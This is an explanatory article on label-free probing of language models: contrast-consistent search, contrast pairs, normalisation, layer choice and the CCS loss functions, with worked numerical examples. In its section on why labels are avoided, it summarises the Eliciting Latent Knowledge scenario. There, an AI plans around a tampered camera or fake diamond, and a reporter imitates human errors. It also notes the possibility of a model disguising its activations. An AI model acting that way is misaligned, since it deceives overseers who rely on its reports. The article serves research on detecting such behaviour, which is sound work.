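# Reading what a language model represents without labels

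## What a probe reads, and what "without labels" means

Label-free probing techniques aim to find out what a language model represents about a piece of text without being given the right answers. A researcher records the numbers that a trained model computes while processing some sentences, then fits a very small classifier, called a probe, to those numbers, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In ordinary probing, the researcher also supplies the correct answer for each sentence, and the probe learns to reproduce it. Label-free methods replace the answers with a structural fact, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), for yes-no questions. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because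 a model may hold information that its output omits or contradicts, and people may be unable to check the output themselves.

### From text to activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token's vector, using that vector and the vectors of other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones), and adds the update to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

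The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. "The Sun is a star." has six tokens if the full stop counts as one, so a model with 28 layers produces 168 activations for it. Each is a list of perhaps 1,500 numbers. Work on truth usually takes the activation at the last token, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then.

### What a linear probe computes

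A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a single extra number called the bias. Write h for the activation, θ for the weights and b for the bias. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose activations had only three numbers, with θ = (0.8, 0.4, −1.0) and b = 0.3. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the products are 1.6, −0.4 and −0.5. They sum to 0.7, the bias brings the total to 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the sentence as true. For the activation (−1, 0.5, 1), the products sum to −1.6, the bias brings the total to −1.3, and σ(−1.3) is about 0.21, so the probe classifies that sentence as false.

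The weights θ form a vector with as many dimensions as the activation, so researchers call it a direction and project an activation onto it to get a score. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns 0.73 into 0.27 and 0.21 into 0.79. The sentences still fall into the same two groups, but the labels "true" and "false" are swapped. A method that never sees an answer has trouble determining which group to call "true".

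The standard way to find θ and b is logistic regression. The researcher collects activations with known answers and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit those answers as closely as possible. Because this probe uses labels and label-free methods don't, its score serves as an upper reference, called the supervised ceiling. Burns and colleagues averaged results over five models and ten datasets and got 83.7% for logistic regression and 71.2% for CCS. The models' own answers, calibrated so that each of the two options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. The supervised ceiling is not a strict limit, though. With thousands of weights and at most 600 training questions per dataset, a labelled probe can fit accidents of its training set, so a label-free probe could in principle beat it on new questions.

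Difference in means is a simpler method that also needs labels. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, whatever the cause, which in raw activations could easily be topic or sentence length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that PCA also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying one coordinate by ten may swing the top component towards that coordinate, while in the difference in means it only multiplies the same coordinate by ten.

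Accuracy depends on where the threshold sits, so many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. Chance is 0.5, and a value of 0.1 means that the probe separates the classes well with its sign reversed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, a single direction reached 0.938, and a logistic probe trained with labels, which could use the whole activation, reached 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, the scores fell to 0.792 and 0.854.

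### Where the idea of a direction comes from

The idea that a concept might be a direction is older than today's language models. Earlier systems called word embeddings gave each word one fixed vector, and their users noticed that "man" minus "woman" came out close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used an embedding built on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. It took the difference between the two vectors in each of ten gender pairs, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and ran PCA on the ten differences. One direction accounted for most of the variance, whereas for ten random vectors the variance fell off gradually from one component to the next.

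Ten pairs is a small sample, and the differences were not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested each pair by checking whether a gendered word such as "waitress" lay closer to the female or the male member. With "she" and "he", this test classified 92% of such words correctly; with "Mary" and "John", 75%. The direction also captured more than the dictionary sense of gender. When the researchers projected occupations on the she–he difference, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" landed at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. Words for women and men differ both by definition and in the words that appear near them in newspapers, and the arithmetic cannot separate these differences. Every direction computed from pairs has the same ambiguity.

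Probes come from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network. They compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block they measured. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, but they explain that a linear probe responds to the form of the information as well as its amount. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal code, which contains everything in the picture but wouldn't let a person recognize the lion.

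In their second experiment, on a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% across the early layers before any training. The random weights had already made the digits easier for a linear classifier to separate, so a good probe score alone does not show that a model learned anything about the concept.

Both lines of work draw on the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they criticize most of these papers for assuming the hypothesis without testing it. The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form, that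 every feature a network uses is a direction. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle to do arithmetic on days, though *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that shape.

Lee and colleagues propose to make the claim testable by tying it to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. Their best illustration is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The board was linearly readable, but under a description the researchers had not tried first. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong feature.

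Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue from a simplified mathematical model that next-token training and gradient descent together lead language models to represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues observe that the proof covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, a mismatch nobody has yet explained.

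"Direction" can mean either the vector a model adds when a feature is present or the vector a probe needs to read that feature, and the two can differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". In a two-dimensional example, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) responds to both. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it isolates "cat", although the model never adds anything along (1, −1). A good direction for reading a feature may therefore be a poor choice for changing the model's behaviour.

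### Why anyone would do without labels

Labels make probes better, by 12 percentage points in the figures above. The reason to do without them is that people do not know the answers to some questions and are wrong about others. Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate human text will pick up common misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A probe trained on those raters' labels has the same problem.

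*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives the fullest statement of the problem. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans look good because they end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some way have computed the tampering, but the picture doesn't show it. So the designers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

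Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into answers, while a human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree wherever people label correctly, and the human simulator scores better wherever people make a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake. More labels of the same kind would therefore not favour the translator. The two reporters give different answers about tampering that no viewer could notice, which is the case the designers built the reporter for.

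*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, describes asking the model as the usual way to find out what information it encodes. But a model's output can differ from what its activations encode. Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of their models were robust to this, but the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of a CCS probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result shows that the gap can exist, but one model and one kind of prompt are too little evidence to tell how common it is.

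Burns makes the larger argument for methods without labels in the essay *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Researchers can test methods only on questions whose answers they know, but they want methods that also work on questions beyond human knowledge. Human labels for those harder questions are unavailable or unreliable, which changes the problem for a method that learns from them. The problem may stay the same for a method that never used labels, so its success on ordinary questions is better evidence about the hard ones. Burns expects such a method to be possible because truth is useful for predicting text, useful features often take a simple form such as a direction, and truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey. He also excludes the model's own output as a source of answers, because it is mostly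 a prediction of what people would write.

Burns concedes a weakness in this argument. He guesses that current models may represent only something like "what a human would say is true", and that a separate feature for what the model itself computes to be true may appear only in later, more capable models. Both features would obey the logical rules, and they mostly agree on questions that people can answer, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy on those questions which one a probe has found. Burns replies that a model should contain only a few such truth-like features, which researchers could list and then tell apart with a little extra information. This is a conjecture about future models that his paper did not test. The argument also assumes that the model does not actively disguise its activations.

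### Four degrees of supervision

Papers use "unsupervised" loosely, for methods that differ in what a person has to supply. Comparisons between these methods are misleading when they overlook that one of them was given more human input.

| Degree | What a person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Questions, each with two opposite answers attached | A CCS probe before anyone decides which end means "true" |
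| One sign bit | The same, plus one decision about which end means "true" | The CCS accuracies that Burns and colleagues report |
| Answer-dependent pairs | Pairs whose author had to know which statement is true | "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet" |
| Full labels | The right answer for every training example | Logistic regression, difference in means |

Burns and colleagues scored each probe with both signs and kept the better result, so their accuracies belong in the second row. They describe a way to choose the sign without labels, but did not use it for those figures.

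Writing an answer-dependent pair requires knowing the answer, but the algorithm that uses the pair may not use the information about which sentence is true. This makes such pairs easy to mistake for label-free data. Vicidomini proves that a close relative of PCA does not use this information. Let d be the difference between the two activations of a pair. The method depends on the data only through the sum of d dᵀ over all pairs. Swapping the two sentences turns d into −d, and (−d)(−d)ᵀ equals d dᵀ, so the direction stays the same up to its sign. Yet writing one true and one false sentence about the Sun still takes some knowledge of astronomy. Attaching "Yes" and "No" to the question "Is the Sun a star?" takes none, and this procedure works equally well for a question that nobody can answer.

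Labels can also influence the results indirectly. Choosing the best layer by its score on labelled data is a form of supervision, and it inflates the result. When Vicidomini shuffled the labels and reran the whole search over 29 layers, the best layer still averaged an AUROC of 0.588, above the nominal chance level of 0.5. The model's own training may also have included labels. T0, one of the six models in the 2022 experiments, had trained on nine of the ten test datasets, so Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages. "Without labels" describes how the probe is fitted, but measuring its accuracy always requires labels.

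### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a property must be extractable from a model's activations for the model to use it, but that the model may not use every extractable property.

Such cases are easy to produce. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained small networks on tasks to which a property of the input was irrelevant, and probes still recovered the property at well above chance, even when it was random noise. Networks with less capacity did the task just as well, but the probes did worse on them, which suggests that the larger networks had kept the property because they had capacity to spare. Language models often miscount the letters in a word, but in *From Early Encoding to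 Late Suppression* (2026), probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model then answered correctly. Accuracy fell below 80% at the final token, where the model produces its answer.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's limits and attempts to repair them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two repairs, which address different doubts. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and trains a second probe to predict it. If that probe does nearly as well as the real one, the real score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. In the other repair, the researcher removes the property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers who did this in 2021 found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with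 how much the property mattered to the task. Adding a truth direction back into a running model is a similar intervention, and it can fail even when the direction classifies statements very well.

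## Building contrast pairs and choosing where to read

Before fitting a label-free probe, a researcher must choose which texts to run through the model and which of its activations to keep. These choices may matter more than the fitting. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) compares CCS with two simpler methods and suggests that much of their performance comes from the contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, so subtracting one input's activations from the other's removes most of what they share, such as the topic.

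### Three ways to build a pair

The most common contrast pair is one question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The answers can be any two words that exclude each other. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative, then appended "positive" to one copy and "negative" to the other. The format also works for statements. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show the model a maths problem with a proposed solution, add "I think this claim is", and complete the sentence both ways.

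Such pairs need no labels, but Burns and colleagues used labels to prepare the datasets for their 2022 experiments. Two of the ten datasets ask for the topic of a text, out of four topics in one and fourteen in the other. To get two options, they paired the correct topic with a random wrong one and shuffled the order. This guarantees that exactly one option is right. Someone with an unlabelled news article might offer two wrong topics, and then the halves of the pair would not be opposites. Burns and colleagues also balanced the labels in every dataset. The probe is still not given the right answers, but its data is tidier than a user with truly unlabelled questions would have.

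Another way is to pair a statement with its negation, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". This needs no labels either, since you can insert "not" without knowing where Paris is. Vicidomini avoided negation, mainly because it adds a token, which shifts the position of everything after it, and because models have a separate direction related to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

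Algebra shows how that second direction interferes. Suppose a true statement adds a vector g to the activation and a false one adds −g, however the statement is worded. Suppose each statement also adds a second vector, q, with the same sign as g in affirmative sentences and the opposite sign in negated ones.

| Statement | Truth | Added to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | g + q |
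| Paris is not in France | false | −g + q |
| Paris is in Spain | false | −g − q |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | g − q |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 2g, the part of the signal that doesn't depend on wording. Subtracting the third row from the first gives 2g + 2q, which also includes q. So a negation pair can isolate truth better than a pair of affirmative sentences, if another step removes the constant difference that the word "not" adds.

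The first and third rows form a pair of the remaining type, a true and a false completion of one stem, like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Both sentences are affirmative and usually similar in length. But such pairs are answer-dependent, because their author has to know which sentence is true, even if the fitting method ignores that information. Taking the pairs from a dataset such as CounterFact saves the researcher work but doesn't reduce the supervision, because the dataset's makers supplied the answers. For concepts such as honesty, researchers often pair two instructions to the model instead of two answers.

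### Removing the appended word

The halves of a Yes/No pair differ in two ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The appended word can easily leave the larger trace in the activations. Burns and colleagues remove it by normalisation, which subtracts from each half its own average:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

Here h⁺ is the activation for a question answered "Yes", μ⁺ is the average of all such activations, and h⁻ and μ⁻ are the corresponding activation and average for "No".

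Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first representing the appended word and the second representing truth. The right answer is yes for two of four questions. For each question, the "Yes" half of the pair is (3, t) and the "No" half is (−3, −t), where t is 1 if the right answer is yes and −1 otherwise. The values of t sum to zero over the four questions, so the "Yes" halves average (3, 0) and the "No" halves average (−3, 0).

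| Right answer | "Yes" half | "No" half | "Yes" half, normalised | "No" half, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (two questions) | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| no (two questions) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Before normalisation, a probe with weights (1, 0) and no bias gives every "Yes" input a probability of 0.95 and every "No" input 0.05. These probabilities are confident, and the two for each question add up to one, so the probe would satisfy CCS. But it answers "yes" to all four questions and gets only two right. After normalisation, the same probe outputs 0.5 for every input, while a probe with weights (0, 1) gives 0.73 to each true input and 0.27 to each false one.

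Canavan and colleagues subtract only the averages. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they consider this step not essential, and they normalise each question template separately when they use several.

Normalisation removes only what is constant across questions. Suppose the model records the appended word more strongly after short questions, with a value of 4 or −4 along the first axis, than after long ones, with 2 or −2. If two of the four questions are short, the averages are still 3 and −3. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for each short question, and −1 and 1 for each long one. These values have opposite signs within each pair and split the questions into two equal groups, as truth does. A probe could therefore meet every requirement of CCS while sorting the questions by length.

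The same goes for any feature that flips with the answer and varies between questions, such as whether the answer agrees with an opinion stated in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) therefore groups the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately.

Normalisation can also remove too much. The example works because half the answers are yes. If the answers were uneven, the averages would also contain some of the truth signal. This mistake is easy to make with pairs of true and false completions. If a dataset always lists the true sentence first, the average of the first sentences contains the whole constant part of the truth signal, and subtracting it removes what the probe is supposed to find. Vicidomini avoids the problem by using the raw differences without subtracting averages. Randomising the order of the sentences in each pair before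 normalising would also work.

### Which token to read

Researchers usually read the model's activations at the last token, but that token can be the answer itself. This does little harm in a Yes/No pair, because the same two words recur in every pair and normalisation subtracts their average effect on the activations. Completions such as "star" and "planet" change from pair to pair, so they have no constant effect to subtract.

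Vicidomini therefore ends every sentence with a full stop and takes the activation there. At layer 0, where the model has looked up the token vectors but computed nothing, both sentences of a pair have identical activations, and AUROC is exactly 0.500. Without the full stop, it averaged 0.534 over six models. Leaving out the full stop had a larger effect on the average gap between a probe trained with labels and the single direction, which fell from 0.094 to 0.016. That smaller gap would have suggested that truth fits almost perfectly on one direction in every model, when the direction was largely picking up the identity of the last word.

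The answer can come early in the prompt. Burns and colleagues put "positive" or "negative" in an introductory sentence, followed it with the review, and took the activation at the last token. They used DeBERTa without fine-tuning it on question-like tasks. CCS reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews, while a method based on the model's outputs at the same token reached 71.6%. This is one dataset with an easy task, but it shows that a probe can recover the judgement some distance from the answer word.

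An independent replication of CCS in 2023 found a case where this fails. It added suffixes after the answer and tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets that each model handled well. GPT-J is an ordinary next-token predictor with 28 layers. At its last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a judgement ("Mark for this question:") sometimes lowered the accuracy of CCS sharply. Eight layers earlier, the same suffixes lowered it much less. Without a suffix, the two layers gave about the same accuracy, so a test on the standard format would not have revealed the weakness. The suffixes did not affect accuracy at either depth in UnifiedQA's encoder.

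A plausible explanation is that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly what helps to predict the next token. The truth of the answer helps with that prediction directly after "Yes", but after "Mark for this question:" the model has to predict a mark. This explanation is incomplete, because logistic regression kept its accuracy at the last layer with the same suffixes, which means the information was still there in linear form and CCS failed to find it.

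The wording around a statement can also change the direction itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used labels to fit probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Replacing the final colon with a full stop barely changed the direction for the templated statements, but dropping the word "Answer" brought it back close to the direction for bare statements. A probe should therefore be used with the template it was fitted on, or at least tested on both templates.

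### Middle layers and last layers

Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, for simplicity, but also ran CCS on every second layer of all six models. In T5 and UnifiedQA, layers in the middle of the network gave higher accuracy than those at the end. Both models have an encoder that processes the input, followed by a decoder that produces the output, so the end of the encoder lies in the middle of the network. To probe the encoder, the researchers had to give it the question and the proposed answer together, because the question alone would have produced identical activations for both halves of the pair.

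The encoder and decoder differed most clearly with the misleading prefixes described earlier. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder states fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, close to the drop in accuracy of the model's own answers, while accuracy on the encoder states did not fall. Burns and colleagues infer that middle layers are less tied to the output and so more robust when the output is wrong. But they add that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the misleading prefix may have confused UnifiedQA because it was unusual, not because it was false. The comparison shows that the encoder states are robust to a disturbance of the output, but it doesn't show that they represent the truth while the model states a falsehood.

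Reading from the middle layers is only a rough rule. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to nine types of labelled statement at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and found that no layer was best for all nine. Probes for simple facts about cities were almost perfect from layer 4. Probes for arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for counting how many of five cities lie in a given country became accurate only at much later layers.

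Their next test shows that high accuracy at an early layer can be misleading. They applied the probes trained on affirmative city statements to negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both forms well.

The vectors g and q from the table above explain this reversal. A probe trained on affirmative sentences learns roughly g + q. A true negated statement adds g − q, so its score on that probe is (g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|², which is negative when q is longer than g. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the part that flips with negation (q) explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general part (g) about 0.1. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general part dominated in later layers. These results come from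 labelled probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, but a label-free probe has to find its direction in the same activations.

### Choosing a layer without labels

Without labels, a user cannot pick the layer with the highest accuracy. The simplest substitute is to read at a fixed depth. Across Vicidomini's 14 small models, the best layer ranged from block 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B to block 20 of 32 in one of the Granite models, so a layer near the middle is a reasonable starting point, though the range is wide. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which used labelled probes to detect hallucinations, found that only cross-validation, which requires labels, consistently matched the best single layer.

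Another option is to compare layers by the CCS loss, which CCS minimises to make a probe's answers consistent and confident, and which can be computed without labels. Burns and colleagues used it to choose between encoder and decoder, picking the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. The same method could rank individual layers. Computing the loss on pairs that the probe was not fitted to gives a better comparison, because a probe can reach a low loss on its own training pairs at almost any layer.

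CCS also gives different results from different random starting points, which adds noise to such a comparison. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) turn CCS into a problem with an exact solution that does not depend on the starting point. Their method gives each direction an eigenvalue that describes its contrast consistency, and these eigenvalues might be a steadier basis for comparing layers. With either measure, a good value shows that some feature flips reliably between the halves of the pairs, but that feature could be question length.

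Results on a related problem suggest that label-free selection can work. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) used a measure of how far probability distributions differ to choose which layer to amplify so that a model makes better use of the text in its prompt. The label-free choice generally gave worse results than a choice based on labelled examples, but in two Llama models both methods picked the same layer.

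The reversal on negated sentences suggests a more specific check. A user can fit a probe at each layer on Yes/No questions or affirmative statements, then apply it to new statements and their negations. Where q is longer than g, a probe along g + q classifies "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same way, so the user can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing where Paris is. Adding a harmless suffix and counting how many answers change would also reveal layers like GPT-J's last one. These checks rule out some bad layers without labels, though passing them would not prove that a probe tracks truth. Poulis and colleagues did not try selecting layers this way.

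Published work often uses labels to choose the layer, which is easier. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measuring that performance requires the right answers. Their paper reports that label-free methods fail on harder data, and the failures are more convincing because the methods had this help. In a paper reporting success, the same choice would inflate the result. Vicidomini also selects the layer with labels, but reports the inflation. According to Poulis and colleagues, earlier studies of truth directions chose layers either by swapping activations between runs to see which ones affected the output, or by dividing the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group. Computing that ratio requires knowing which statements are true. Labels can also be needed for choices other than the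 layer. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) proposes a variant of CCS with an additional setting that needs labels, and leaves a label-free way of setting it to future work.

A compromise is to choose the layer using questions with known answers, then apply the probe at that layer to questions without known answers. This is honest if the researcher reports it, but it assumes that the same layer is best for both sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best layer differed between facts and arithmetic, so a layer chosen on simple facts may be too early for problems that take several steps.

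## Fitting a probe by logical consistency

After choosing the pairs, the token and the layer, a researcher has two normalised activations for each question, one for "Yes" and one for "No", but doesn't know which answer is right. CCS fits a probe to these activations using two facts: "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right, and one of them must be. A probe consistent with both facts must give one answer in each pair a high probability and the other a low one.

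### The two losses

The probe is the linear one from the start, applied to normalised activations:

p = σ(θ·h̃ + b)

For the "Yes" half of a pair it outputs p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is the right answer. For the "No" half it outputs p⁻, the probability that "No" is. Training adjusts θ and b to reduce a loss, which is a number that grows as the outputs get worse by some standard. CCS uses two losses, adds them up for each question and averages the sum over all questions:

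consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min{p⁺, p⁻}²

The consistency loss is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, so it approaches zero when the probe is nearly certain that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

Each loss has a useless solution when minimized alone. A probe whose weights and bias are all zero outputs 0.5 for every input. Its consistency loss is zero because the two outputs add up to one, but it doesn't distinguish between the answers. A probe with a very large negative bias outputs almost 0 for every input, so its confidence loss is close to zero even though it assigns almost no probability to either answer. Adding the losses penalizes both probes, since the first has a confidence loss of 0.25 and the second has a consistency loss of almost 1.

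### One pair worked through

If a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the two add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total loss is 0.05. The table compares this probe with others. Its last column uses a corrected confidence loss, explained below.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Total, corrected |
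|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last three rows show probes that ignore their input. For a constant output k, the original loss is (2k − 1)² + k², or 5k² − 4k + 1, which has a minimum of 0.20 at k = 0.4. A user can treat 0.20 as a rough benchmark that needs no labels. If a probe's average loss on new pairs is not clearly below 0.20, the probe is doing no better than a constant.

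The best constant is 0.4, which is odd because nothing in the problem favours doubt over belief. The second row is odd in the same way. Its probe is the first one with the sign reversed, so it sorts the questions into the same groups, yet it has less than half the loss. Both results occur because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The first probe's most confident output is 0.9, which does not lower its confidence loss.

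*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* removes this downward bias with a symmetric confidence loss:

min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}²

Now the first probe's smallest term is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so its total loss falls to 0.02 and ties with that of its reversal. The constants 0.4 and 0.6 tie as well. The original bias favoured pairs of probabilities that add up to less than one, which doesn't help to decide which group of answers is true. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 and one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9 both have a loss of 0.01 under either version, so the sign has to be determined some other way.

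### Training and prediction

Burns and colleagues start θ at a random unit vector. They add a constant 1 to the end of every activation so the bias becomes one more weight. Then they run AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, for 1,000 passes with a learning rate of 0.01. They do this ten times from different random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which they can select without labels. Training is fast because the probe is small.

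The restarts matter because the result depends on where training begins. Suppose the probe initially outputs 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.45 for "No". The confidence loss pushes the smaller output down, and the consistency loss then pushes the larger one up. If these initial values were swapped, the same losses would push the outputs the other way. So training tends to amplify the initial difference between the two outputs for each question. But all the questions share one set of weights, which limits how many accidental differences can persist, and training has to find one direction that separates the halves of most pairs.

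In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reports many probes at right angles to one another that all reach a low loss and high accuracy. Keeping the best of ten runs therefore means choosing among several probes with about the same loss, which is the only measure available without labels. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to find features that really resemble truth.

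An output of 0.9 from the probe does not mean a 90% chance of being right. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a probe that puts the two halves of every pair on opposite sides of 0.5 can always reduce its loss by scaling up its weights far enough. How large the weights become depends on the optimiser's settings and on when training stops. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

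For a new question, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ, because training only encourages them to agree. CCS takes their average:

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the two estimates are 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and their average is 0.85. If someone has determined that high scores mean "true", the predicted answer is "Yes", because 0.85 is above 0.5.

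The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Both outputs come from the same weights, bias and increasing sigmoid, so this happens exactly when θ·(h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) is positive. The bias affects training but not the answer. A trained CCS probe therefore classifies a question by projecting the difference between its two activations onto θ and checking the sign.

### What each loss contributes

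The derivation from logic suggests that consistency matters most and that the confidence loss is there to rule out the answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing one loss at a time. They used the symmetric confidence loss, layer 16 of Llama-2-7b (an open next-token predictor with 7 billion parameters), five datasets on which the full method worked well, and 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
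|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy by at most six points, while removing the confidence loss lowered it by 26 to 35. Schouten and Bloem then tried other ways to prevent the degenerate probe, which outputs 0.5 for every input. They fixed the length of θ at one, so the weights could not shrink to zero, and they deleted the directions along which the training data did not vary. With either change or both, accuracy under the consistency loss alone stayed between 58% and 77%, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out the degenerate probe.

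Suppose the activations barely vary along one direction, and the two halves of a pair project to 0.01 and 0.02. The probe outputs 0.5025 and 0.5050, and the consistency loss is about 0.00006. Along a good truth direction, the halves might project to 2.2 and −1.4. The probe then outputs roughly 0.9 and 0.2, as in the worked pair, and the consistency loss is 0.01. Minimizing the consistency loss alone would therefore select the first direction, even though the probe puts both halves above 0.5 there.

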